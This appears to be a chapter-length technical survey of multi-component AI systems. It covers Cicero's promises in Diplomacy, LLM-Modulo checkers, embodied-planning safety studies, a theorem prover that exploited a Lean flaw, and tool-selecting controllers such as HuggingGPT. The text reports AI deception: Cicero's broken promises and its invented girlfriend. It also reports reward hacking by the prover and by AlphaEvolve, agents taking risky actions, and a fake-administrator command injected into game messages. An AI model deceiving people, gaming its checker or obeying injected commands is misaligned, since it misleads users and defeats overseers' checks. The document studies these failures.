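Cicero played 40 league games between August and October 2022, and Meta did not tell the other players that one of them was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its 82 opponents' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Turns lasted five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide the mistakes in Cicero's messages.

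To test the dialogue model separately from the rest of the system, Meta had two expert players grade messages for 126 game situations, before any filtering:

| Information given to the dialogue model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with Cicero's plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| Conversation and game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
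| Conversation, game state and intents | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

Adding intents to a model that already had the game state raised consistency with the plan by 9.5 percentage points. No version had intents without the game state, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding intents first. Even the model given neither the game state nor intents wrote messages consistent with the plan three-quarters of the time, probably because many messages don't commit the sender to anything specific. With intents, 9 of the 126 messages still failed to match the plan. The graders had co-written the paper and picked the situations themselves, though they didn't know which model had written which message.

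Meta also ran games between versions of the system. When it replaced the self-play value function with one learned only from human games, Cicero's average score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8%. Removing the intents or the filters left the score the same or better. Without them, Cicero sent more messages, and the imitation agents responded to the number of friendly messages rather than their content. When the opponents were copies of Cicero, sending more messages made almost no difference.

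### The 2024 re-examination

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how much Cicero's language contributes to its results. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, of which three could send messages and four were silent. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games. Messages about game actions produced the best results, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

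This is good evidence that language does little to help Cicero against copies of itself. It's weaker evidence about language in general, because Meta's own tests had already found that copies of Cicero barely respond to extra talk. People may respond more. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that human players who used more negotiation tactics, such as discussing moves or building rapport, tended to gain more supply centres. But the strongest correlation was only 0.24, and players who are doing well may simply have more to talk about.

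Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had the same chance. Whichever of the seven powers it played, it finished with more supply centres on average than people playing that power. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0.

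Cicero was less impressive as a negotiator. When it suggested a move that a person hadn't been planning, the person made it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the suggestion came from another person. Together with the self-play results, this suggests most of Cicero's strength came from the planner.

### Counting broken promises

The same 24 games provide the best available figures on how often Cicero broke its commitments. The researchers built a detector that translates messages into moves and compares them with the sender's final orders. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people as broken commitments, compared with 1.5% of the messages between people. Yet players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people.

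Part of this suspicion may be directed at machines in general. The players knew that some of their opponents were AI, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which. They were also poor at spotting lies. Recipients identified five of the 45 lies that people admitted to telling other people in their messages.

The detector has serious limits too. Its precision was 0.51, so about half of the messages it flagged were not broken commitments. Its recall was 0.71, so it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. The comparison between Cicero and people holds only if the detector errs about equally on both. The detector also works move by move, so it can't recognise the betrayal of an alliance agreed in general terms.

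The comparison also depends on whether broken promises are counted per message or per game. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107, so a rate per message favours Cicero if many of its extra messages contained no promise. Among messages to all recipients, the detector flagged 130 from Cicero and 98 from people, or 1.3 per seat for Cicero and 1.4 for people. By this count, Cicero broke promises about as often per game as a human player did.

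### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They did this mainly by basing every message on the move Cicero planned to make at the time, which they say maximises its honesty. The training data labels and the mismatch filter served the same purpose.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and reached the opposite conclusion. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition concerns behavior and doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals. They give four main examples:

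- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England its help if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, it wrote to Germany that it was ready to attack.
- Playing France, Cicero agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- Playing Austria, Cicero attacked Russia after making a non-aggression agreement.
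- After a ten-minute technical outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been. It replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues were looking for deception when they chose these cases, so the cases show that it happened but not how often. In some of the cases, but not all, the message could have been true when Cicero sent it.

### How a true message becomes a broken promise

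The following case uses the rules from the paper and invented scores. Cicero is playing France.

1. The planner compares two orders. Keeping the fleet out of the English Channel has an expected score of 0.200, and moving in has one of 0.195. The plan is to stay out.
2. The dialogue model receives this plan as an intent and writes to England that the fleet will stay out. The message is accurate.
3. Germany writes that it will attack England this turn. The planner runs again with a new forecast, and moving into the Channel now has an expected score of 0.230.
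4. The promise to England adds 0.009 to the option of staying out, as calculated earlier. The totals are 0.209 for staying out and 0.230 for moving in, so the plan changes.
5. The turn ends before Cicero writes to England again. It submits its latest orders, and England finds a French fleet in the Channel.

As in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, every component worked as designed. The dialogue model reported the plan correctly, and the planner responded sensibly to new information. But nothing in the design requires Cicero to keep to a plan it has announced or to tell England when the plan changes.

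Other features of the system make this outcome more likely. If Cicero writes to England again, the value filter may discard an honest update, because a warning would help England defend itself. Meta also ran the conversation with each player on a separate machine to keep up with the fast games. A message from Germany did not interrupt a reply to England already under way, so that reply could be slightly out of date when Cicero sent it.

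Cicero's promises about later turns are even less grounded in planning, because the planner works out only the current turn. The rest of the intent comes from the model that imitates people. When Cicero agrees to a lasting peace, the message reflects what a human player would probably do next, and nothing in the planner binds Cicero to keep the peace.

### What a changed plan cannot explain

A changed plan could explain the demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia, but not the girlfriend message, which wasn't about a move. Players in the training data chatted about their personal lives, and Bakhtin and colleagues knew that this led the dialogue model to invent personal details about itself. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The lie about a girlfriend came from the language model, and the filter failed to stop it.

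The North Sea case is harder. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it had arranged the betrayal with Germany before it made the promise to England. This rules out the simple sequence above but doesn't identify the component responsible. The transcript includes what Cicero wrote to Germany but not the orders the planner had selected when Cicero wrote to England, so the plan might have switched away from the attack and then back again.

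The promise to England was also conditional. An intent is a list of orders and cannot express a condition such as "if anyone invades", so the mismatch filter had nothing definite to compare the promise with. The dialogue model may have produced the kind of reassurance that human players write in that position. Or the value filter may have kept the reassurance and discarded franker messages because Cicero stood to gain more if England suspected nothing. In that case the deception would come from the planner's objective, even though the language model wrote the words.

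| Explanation | Source of the deception | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan changed after a true message | The way the planner and the language model are joined | A correction to the other player whenever the plan changes, or a higher cost for breaking promises |
| The message went beyond what the intent could express | The language model and the format of the intents | Intents that cover conditions and later turns, or stricter filters |
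| The value filter favoured a misleading message | The planner's objective | A filter that gives no credit for benefits from a false belief |

Cicero's logs could help decide between these explanations. If the intent behind the message to England already included the attack, the plan had not changed. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's intents in their own games, but used them to measure persuasion. They tested for broken commitments by comparing messages only with final orders, so their test can't distinguish a promise that was false from the start from one that became false later.

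None of this makes any difference to the person playing England, and Park and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their definition of deception. By that definition, they are right that Cicero deceived people and that Meta's measures didn't prevent it. Calling the deception premeditated is a stronger claim, because it depends on what the plan was at the time.

The distinction matters to a developer because training the dialogue model to be more honest would not have prevented the Channel case, where the message was already true. Raising λ would lead Cicero to keep more promises, but it would also increase the penalty on any move that people rarely make, so Cicero would probably play worse even where it had promised nothing.

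### One model that both plans and speaks

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without a separate planner. This is recent. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reported that only three of the models it tested, o1, o1-preview and GPT-4o, could finish a minimal single-player version of the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, then built a harness that describes the board in text and lists each unit's legal moves and nearby threats. With it, even models of 24 billion parameters completed full games. The same model writes the messages and selects the orders. (*DipLLM* (2025) also gives the choice of moves to a language model, but in the version of the game without messages, where there are no promises to break.)

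Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models over eight games each, with GPT-4o as the judge. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. The models broke 60% to 78% of promises to support another player's unit or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral, which are easier to keep.

These rates can't be compared directly with Cicero's 0.76%, because they are percentages of promises, while Cicero's figure is a percentage of all messages. If one in twenty of Cicero's messages contained a promise that the detector could check, its rate would be about 15% of promises. The judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game software rejected 6% to 14% of the orders from the models in the wider benchmark as invalid, so some of the broken promises probably resulted from invalid orders. The models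 also played against other language models, so the study doesn't measure how they would treat people.

Other evidence suggests that removing the separate planner wouldn't remove the risk, because language models can break promises for gain on their own. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested frontier models in one-shot games in which players publicly announce their moves before making them. The payoffs are fully specified, so the researchers could list every opportunity to break a promise and see who would benefit. The models readily broke promises when it was in their interest.

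Deception is harder to trace in a single language model than in Cicero. Cicero's latest intent becomes its move, so a researcher with the logs can compare what the system planned with what it wrote. A single language model has no equivalent record. *When Agents Lie* (2026) addresses this by adding a private planning stage to repeated games, which separates promises a model planned to break from those it broke later. The method works only if the written plan is a fair guide to what produces the move. Park and colleagues review evidence that models' explanations of their own answers can misrepresent how the models reached those answers.

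The harness still matters when one model does everything. Duffy and colleagues left a small model, Devstral Small, unchanged but rewrote its instructions to discourage defensive play. Its win rate as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten. They did not report whether the more aggressive instructions also led to more broken promises.

A single model may also be easier to manipulate. In another of their experiments, one player's messages included a fake administrator's command that told the recipient to obey. This succeeded 31% of the time against Mistral Small, the only model they tested as a target, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient stopped rating the sender as an enemy, so the experiment doesn't show that the command would also have changed the recipient's orders. But the same model that reads the command also chooses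 those orders. In Cicero, such a message could at most have changed the forecast, and the planner would still have compared the expected scores.

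## Language models that propose plans and checkers that accept or reject them

Cicero's planner chose the moves and its language model put them into words. In many other systems, the language model drafts a plan and a checker decides whether the system may use it. Cicero's message filters were also checkers, but they tested messages rather than plans. A checker can remove much of the risk in the model's drafts, but only the risks it tests for.

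### The propose-and-check loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a general design for such systems, which they called LLM-Modulo. It relies on a domain model, a formal list of the actions that are possible in some setting. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. A robot arm can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, for example, and afterwards the arm is holding the block. The loop runs as follows:

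1. The language model receives the problem and drafts a plan.
2. A language model, often the same one, translates the draft into the notation that the checkers need.
3. The checkers test the draft against the domain model. For plans in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, a program called VAL steps through the actions and confirms that each one is possible and that the last one leaves the goal achieved.
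4. If a checker rejects the draft, its criticism goes back to the language model in a new prompt. This may be a bare rejection, a single fault or a full list of faults.
5. The loop repeats until every checker of correctness accepts a draft, or until the system reaches its limit on rounds.

Other checkers, which may be language models, can judge style, such as whether a plan suits the user's preferences. People help write the domain model and clarify the problem, but they don't take part in the rounds of proposing and checking plans.

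With VAL checking its plans, GPT-4 solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds. On its own, it solved about 34% in the paper's main comparison. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, the success rate with VAL was only about 10%, because GPT-4 rarely drafted a plausible plan. A checker that only rejects plans can't complete a task until the model drafts a good one.

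The claim in the paper's full title, that language models can't plan, had good evidence behind it in 2024 but is now out of date. At the time, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans, averaged over several domains, ran without errors and reached the goal. GPT-4 was also poor at checking its own answers. On graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours, its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct ones and moved on to wrong ones. By November 2025, five models could produce valid plans for more than 90% of the tasks in a large test of robot planning. Those tasks were different, so the two percentages don't measure progress exactly, but the gap is too large for the 2024 claim to still hold. The argument for an external checker is less affected, because a model that usually plans well can still produce a dangerous plan.

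### What the guarantee covers

A checker is sound if every plan it accepts is correct according to its domain model. LLM-Modulo inherits this guarantee from its correctness checkers, however unreliable the language model is. But the guarantee does not cover hazards that the domain model leaves out.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot told to put down a knife by someone who mentions that a child is nearby. The robot could plan to go to the table and leave the knife on it, or to go there and shut the knife in the drawer. If the domain model covers only where the robot can move and what it can hold, both plans are correct and a sound checker will accept either.

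The guarantee also does not cover mistakes in translating the goal. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier test, Planetarium, in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. Software could read 96.1% of the translations and solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original descriptions. When the meaning differs, a sound checker might well approve a plan that solves the translated problem but not the original one.

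Mathematicians have the same difficulty with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The computer can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to make sure that the statement matches the problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe how an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only in a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the system found a trivial proof. Their audit of five collections of Lean problems, including many modified copies, found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, such as statements with a counterexample.

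In LLM-Modulo, the language model can also help an expert write the domain model. This saves a lot of work but may weaken the separation between the language model and the checker. A language model that overlooks a danger to a child when it plans could also leave that danger out of the domain model, and the expert would then be the only remaining safeguard.

### The unsafe share of accepted plans

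Let u be the share of the language model's proposals that are unsafe. The checker accepts unsafe proposals at rate f and safe ones at rate t. Out of all proposals, a share uf is both unsafe and accepted, while a share (1 − u)t is both safe and accepted. The unsafe share of accepted plans is therefore

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{uf}{uf + (1-u)t}$$

The numerator is the earlier formula for the probability that the language model proposes a bad plan and the checker accepts it. Dividing it by the total acceptance rate gives the probability that a plan the system uses is bad.

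Suppose that t is 0.9, u is 0.9 and f is 0.05. Of 1,000 proposals, 900 are unsafe and the checker accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 90 of the 100 safe ones. So 45 of the 135 accepted plans are unsafe, or one in three, even though the checker catches 95% of unsafe plans. The results for a better model and a worse checker are:

| Unsafe share of proposals | Unsafe share of accepted plans, f = 0.05 | Unsafe share of accepted plans, f = 0.5 |
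|---|---|---|
| u = 0.9 | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| u = 0.2 | 1.4% | 12.2% |

In this example, the better model with the poor checker is safer than the worse model with the good checker. The reason is easier to see in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{f}{t}$$

The first factor depends on the language model and the second on the checker. Lowering u from 0.9 to 0.2 divides the odds by 36, whichever checker the developer uses, and lowering f from 0.5 to 0.05 divides them by 10. The 36-fold reduction assumes that f stays the same when the model changes, but f may rise because better models' mistakes can be harder to catch.

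The unsafe share of accepted plans also depends on how often the checker accepts safe ones. If 20% of proposed plans are unsafe and the checker accepts 5% of those, lowering its acceptance rate for safe plans from 90% to 30% raises the unsafe share of accepted plans from 1.4% to 4%. A stricter checker makes accepted plans safer only if it cuts the acceptance rate for unsafe plans by a larger proportion than the rate for safe plans.

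Retries raise the risk per task, even when the model and checker stay the same. With u at 0.9 and f at 0.05, a single round ends with an unsafe accepted plan in 4.5% of tasks and with no plan at all in 86.5%. If the system tries up to 15 times and each draft is independent, 29.5% of tasks end with an unsafe accepted plan. In practice, the checker's feedback should improve later drafts, so this estimate is probably too pessimistic for faults that the checker can describe. The model gets no such feedback on faults that the checker doesn't test for.

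### Valid plans and safe plans

In the study with the knife, published in April 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined how often a capable model's plans are unsafe. They built 12,279 planning tasks from household-robot datasets, a database of social norms and records of injuries from US emergency departments. A language model turned this material into formal tasks. Planning software then confirmed that each task had both a safe solution and a dangerous one, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks.

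Each danger is a rule that pairs an action with a condition, such as putting a knife on a table while a child is near it. A program runs the plan and adds to a danger counter whenever an action occurs while its paired condition holds. A plan is valid if it reaches the goal, and safe if it also leaves the counter at zero. The program always gives the same plan the same verdict, whereas a language model acting as the judge might not. The 23 models in the study received the facts, including that a child was near the table, but not the danger rules.

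The main results come from 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found hard. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best planner, failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of the tasks but produced dangerous plans on 28.3%. Because the tasks were selected for difficulty and every one contained a danger, the 28.3% figure isn't an estimate of how often a robot would do harm in ordinary use.

To separate planning ability from safety awareness, the researchers also ran the invalid plans. Whenever an action was impossible, the program changed the situation to make it possible and then carried on counting dangers. The share of all plans that trigger no danger under this procedure is what they call safety intention. The models below illustrate the range:

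| Model | Valid plans | Safe share of valid plans | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 41.2% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.2% | 31.5% | 47.2% |

The first three models plan almost equally well, but the dangerous share of their valid plans ranges from under a fifth to over two-fifths. Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 27 percentage points in valid plans but only 4.5 points in safety intention.

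Zhang and colleagues find that the share of plans that are both valid and safe is roughly the share that are valid multiplied by safety intention. This product explains 99% of the variation across the 23 models, but the fit is worse for models in the middle of the range. For Qwen3-Coder the product is 25%, while only 16.8% of its plans were valid and safe. One likely reason is that the procedure skips any action that doesn't exist in the task, so a garbled plan can avoid the danger by accident. This would overstate the safety awareness of weak models and understate how much it varies with model size. However, the researchers inspected 50 plans by hand and agreed with the measure every time. The possible bias also doesn't affect the comparison among the top three models, since nearly all of their plans were valid.

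The study used no checkers, but their effect can be estimated from its figures. A checker that tested only whether plans were valid would catch Gemini's invalid plans (0.4%) but none of its valid, dangerous ones (28.3%). With a weaker planner, such a checker could increase the number of dangerous plans. Qwen3-Coder produced dangerous valid plans on about 36% of tasks. If it had to retry until every task had a valid plan, and the same share of valid plans were dangerous, that figure would rise to about 69%.

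The same kind of checker would reject every dangerous plan in the test if it had the danger rules. Writing such rules for a real home or hospital is harder, especially for social harms, such as interrupting a church service to make a delivery, which no sensor detects directly. GPT-5 produced safe and valid plans for 86.9% of the tasks with physical dangers but only 63.5% of those with social ones.

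### Recognising a danger and acting on it

A language model could serve as the checker where nobody can write complete rules, provided that it recognises dangers better than it avoids them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 cases in which agents had taken risky actions, such as deleting files without finding out whether they mattered. Another language model simulated the tools, so no real files were at stake. The researchers put each case to nine models in three forms:

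| Test | What the model received | Pass rate across models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short general description of the situation and the action, with the question of whether it was risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | The full record of what an agent did, with the same question | 60% to 88% |
| Execution | The record up to the risky step, with the task of continuing | 5% to 26% |

The execution figures come from cases that agents had already handled badly, so typical behavior would look better. In the first two rows, every case was risky and a model passed by answering yes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. These tests give some idea of f because they measure how many dangers a model misses, but they give no idea of t because they don't measure how many safe actions it would reject.

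Tang and colleagues then added a checker that reviewed each proposed action and returned criticism if it found a risk. The checker was the same language model in a separate call, although they describe it as independent. An extra step first rewrote the detailed record as a general description, to take advantage of the models' high scores on the knowledge test. In one case about sharing financial data, the checker without this step flagged the range of dates. With the step, it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

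The checker raised the average pass rate on the execution test from 14% to 69% across the eight models tested with it. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt, without a checker, raised the average to 45%. The checker made the most difference for GPT-4o mini, which passed 27% of the cases with the instructions and 72% with the checker. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved much less, from 69% to 78%. Llama 3.1 70B still failed more than half of the cases with the checker.

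There is some indirect evidence that the checker didn't achieve this by rejecting everything. Helpfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, were about the same with the checker as with the safety instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 1.45 with the checker and 1.52 with the instructions. But language models judged both safety and helpfulness, and most of the models date from 2024, so the effects may differ in size in current systems. A second call to the same model can probably still catch mistakes the first call made. The two calls have different tasks, and their failures are correlated but not identical.

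### Repeated search and blind spots

If a formal checker's domain model omits a hazard, the checker accepts every otherwise valid plan with that hazard, and rechecking the same plan gives the same result. The calculation for 15 rounds doesn't account for this because it treated the checker's misses as random.

Suppose that one draft in 1,000 has a flaw that the checker always misses, and that the task is too hard for the language model to do properly. The checker correctly rejects everything else. The chance that at least one of n independent drafts gets through is

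$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

Suppose every plan the language model drafts for a task is bad, and the checker wrongly accepts 0.1% of bad plans. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1.5% over 15 drafts and 63% over 1,000. Every accepted plan is bad, however rarely the checker is wrong. On easy tasks the system would usually find a good plan first, so the checker's blind spot causes the most trouble on hard tasks, where a success would be most impressive.

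Drafts are often not independent, which can make the problem worse. Many systems use the checker's verdicts to direct the search or to train the language model. The kinds of drafts that pass then become more common, including those that pass because of the blind spot.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports flawed checks in AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Sometimes a solution had to satisfy a condition everywhere, such as being positive, but the evaluator tested only a discrete approximation of it. The search then found solutions that passed the test without satisfying the condition. The researchers call this a "cheating phenomenon", although it required no intention to cheat, only an evaluator that gave invalid solutions high scores.

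### A theorem prover that exploited a flaw in Lean

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of language models that write proofs in Lean, a language whose software can check them. During training, each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. Both models were tested on problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that the 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 problems that the 671-billion-parameter model had not. The smaller model's proofs often used functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the size of sets, while the larger model's proofs didn't. The paper presented this as a skill that the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

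Some of the proofs were false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that these proofs used Lean's `apply?` command, a drafting aid that searches Lean's library for a theorem that might complete the current step and leaves a placeholder where the argument should be. Normally Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete. In versions before 4.20, a particular type error elsewhere in the proof could make Lean stop early without giving this warning, and the functions for cardinal numbers triggered that error. The theorem never reached the kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, but the software around Lean found no warning and counted the problem as solved.

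One Putnam problem is to prove that a certain block of ones in a matrix can't be too large. The model's proof restated the inequality in terms of cardinal numbers and put `apply?` where the argument was needed.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three such proofs, two of them for Putnam problems. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model may have learned to exploit the command while the large one did not, which would help explain the surprising result. This is plausible given the reward, but three proofs don't show how much of the small model's advantage came from the flaw. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), the developers have also reported the exploit.

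Vamshi and Yang provide better figures on its frequency. They ran the small model on Putnam problems and then listed every assumption behind each proof that had passed, to find those that depended on a placeholder:

| Attempts per problem | False proofs from ordinary sampling | False proofs from tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Four times as many attempts produced roughly twice as many false proofs, as one would expect from repeated search against a checker with a fixed flaw. The experiment covered only one model and one flaw, however. Tree search may have produced higher numbers because it scores each approach partly by how many of its proofs pass, so a false pass would lead it to try that approach more often. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the difference to the search method, and they didn't design their experiment to test that.

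Most of the risk in this case was an interaction effect, in the sense used earlier, and it would be wrong to assign the failure to the language model or the kernel alone. The kernel never received a false proof, so it accepted none. The flaw was in the software that sent proofs to the kernel and treated the lack of an error as success. A human mathematician would have little reason to leave `apply?` in a finished proof, so the flaw could do little damage until developers combined the software with a model that they rewarded for passing the check.

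Other developers have handled similar problems in different ways. LeanTree bans `apply?` by default. The prover in *NanoProof* (2026) found 12 incorrect proofs that an older interface to Lean accepted because it didn't pass some steps to the kernel. Its developers now verify every finished proof directly in Lean, outside the interface that the search uses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend making the check during training as strict as possible, which removes known flaws from the reward. A separate final check can also catch unknown flaws, as long as it doesn't share them and its verdicts don't feed back into the search.

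## Language models that choose among other models and tools

The developers of Cicero and of the theorem provers chose every component in advance. In other systems, a language model acts as the controller and chooses components while it works, often from a public library that anyone can contribute to. Part of the risk then comes from people the developer has never dealt with, who wrote the components and the descriptions the controller uses to choose them.

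*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. The system connected ChatGPT, which could then handle only text, to specialist models for images, sound and video on Hugging Face's hub.

### One request in four stages

In one of the paper's examples, the user asks HuggingGPT to read an image, which is a picture of an invoice number. Task planning comes first. The harness sends ChatGPT the request, a list of the available types of task and some worked examples. ChatGPT returns a task list with four fields:

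| Type of task ("task") | Number ("id") | Depends on ("dep") | Input ("args") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text | 0 | −1 | The image file |
| Text to speech | 1 | 0 | The text from task 0 |

The value −1 means that a task doesn't depend on any other. The input of the second task doesn't exist yet, so ChatGPT writes a placeholder with the number of the task that will produce it.

The next stage is model selection. The hub has too many models to describe in one prompt, so ordinary software makes a shortlist. It keeps the models that match the type of task, ranks them by downloads and passes the top few to ChatGPT with their descriptions. ChatGPT names one model and gives a reason for the choice. For the invoice, it picked a Microsoft model that reads printed text and a Facebook model that generates speech.

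During execution, the harness runs the first model, replaces the placeholder with the resulting text and runs the second model. Tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time. In the response stage, ChatGPT receives the request, the task list, the chosen models and their results, then writes a reply with the invoice number and a link to the recording.

The user may have wanted only the text, since "read" was ambiguous, but ChatGPT chose the other meaning when it added a second task to the list. HuggingGPT makes its whole plan in one step, so no later stage revises it.

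### A fault at each stage

Shen and colleagues chose their examples to show the system working, but several contain mistakes. In one conversation, the user asks for an outline drawing of a photo and then for a new image based on that drawing. The task list for the second request gives the original photo as the input instead of the drawing. The controller made this error, and the later stages were unlikely to catch it because the photo was still a valid input for the image generator.

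Another user asked for a dubbed video of an astronaut walking in space. For the voice, ChatGPT chose a model whose name contains "es", the usual code for Spanish, although the text was in English. It chose from a shortlist based on download counts, using descriptions written by the models' authors. When a description is misleading, the error starts with the model's author and enters the result through the controller's choice.

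In the execution stage, the specialist model can be at fault. Given a photo of a tiger, a captioning model from the hub described a zebra lying on a rock. A malicious model could do much more damage, since some model files can run code on the machine that loads them. The controller would not detect this, because it receives only the model's output.

The reply about the tiger left out the zebra. It also described the animal as lying down, although the model that answers questions about images had scored "sitting" higher (83% against 74%). Lying down may well be right, since it matches the caption, but the user couldn't tell that the models' outputs conflicted. The reply about the astronaut was worse, because ChatGPT wrote that it had combined the video and the voice when the task list had no such step and the results were two separate files. The user couldn't tell from this summary that the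 plan was incomplete.

### How errors accumulate

If each of the four stages is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

Execution can also involve many models. The longest plan in Shen and colleagues' test data had 13 tasks. If 13 models were each correct 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 13 would be correct only 51% of the time.

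Assuming that errors are independent is probably too pessimistic, because one language model handles three of the four stages and its errors will tend to fall on the same requests. If all four stages always failed on the same requests, the system would be right 95% of the time. If checks between the stages caught and corrected half of the errors at each stage, all four would be right 90% of the time even if errors were independent.

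Shen and colleagues had three experts grade the system on 130 requests with different language models as the controller:

| Controller | Sensible plans | Sensible choices of model | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 13B | 32.2% | Not reported | 6.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 58.4% | Not reported | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 63.1% |

For GPT-3.5, the first two figures multiply to 66%, close to the 63% of requests it resolved. This suggests that most of its failures began in planning or selection, though the comparison is rough because a system can resolve a request with an odd plan. Vicuna failed much more often after planning, with at most 27% of its sensible plans leading to a resolved request.

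All three controllers chose from the same hub, so the range from 7% to 63% reflects differences between the controllers. On a separate set of 46 harder requests, GPT-4 planned the right tasks for 41% of those that needed a simple sequence and 58% of those that needed a branching structure, compared with 18% and 21% for GPT-3.5. These tests compared only the types of task, not their inputs, so a plan with the wrong photo would have passed. The results are evidence of how much the controller mattered in 2023, but all of these models are long out of date, so the results don't measure how often a current controller plans badly.

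### Tool servers, skills and routers

Later systems have kept much of HuggingGPT's procedure. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which software retrieves a shortlist of tools and adds their descriptions to the prompt, and the language model picks one. The shortlist now typically depends on how well each description matches the request instead of on downloads, so whoever writes a tool's description can influence both the shortlist and the model's choice.

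Many of these tools are available through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that Anthropic released in November 2024. As Padilla explains in *Exposed by Design* (2026), an application connects to a tool server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns a name, a free-text description and an input format for each one. The language model treats the descriptions as trusted text, whoever wrote them. By May 2026, more than 21,000 of these servers were open to the public internet.

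Agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) points out that skills run with the user's own permissions and that malicious ones are hard to stop with existing defences. Those defences look for instructions in places that should contain only data, such as a web page. A malicious skill adds a few instructions to a package that already consists of them, so finding instructions in a skill doesn't show that it is malicious.

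A model router only chooses which of several language models answers each request, usually a cheap one for easy requests and an expensive one for hard ones. OpenAI introduced one in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. If the models differ in what they refuse, the router's choice can determine whether a harmful request gets an answer, which a safety test of the strongest model alone would miss.

### How far descriptions sway the choice

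Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave language models pairs of tools that did exactly the same thing and edited the description of one. They ran each test in both orders, because position matters too. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 made correct use of the first tool in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. The effects of the edits were also large:

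| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1, edited tool against original | Qwen2.5 7B, edited tool against original |
|---|---|---|
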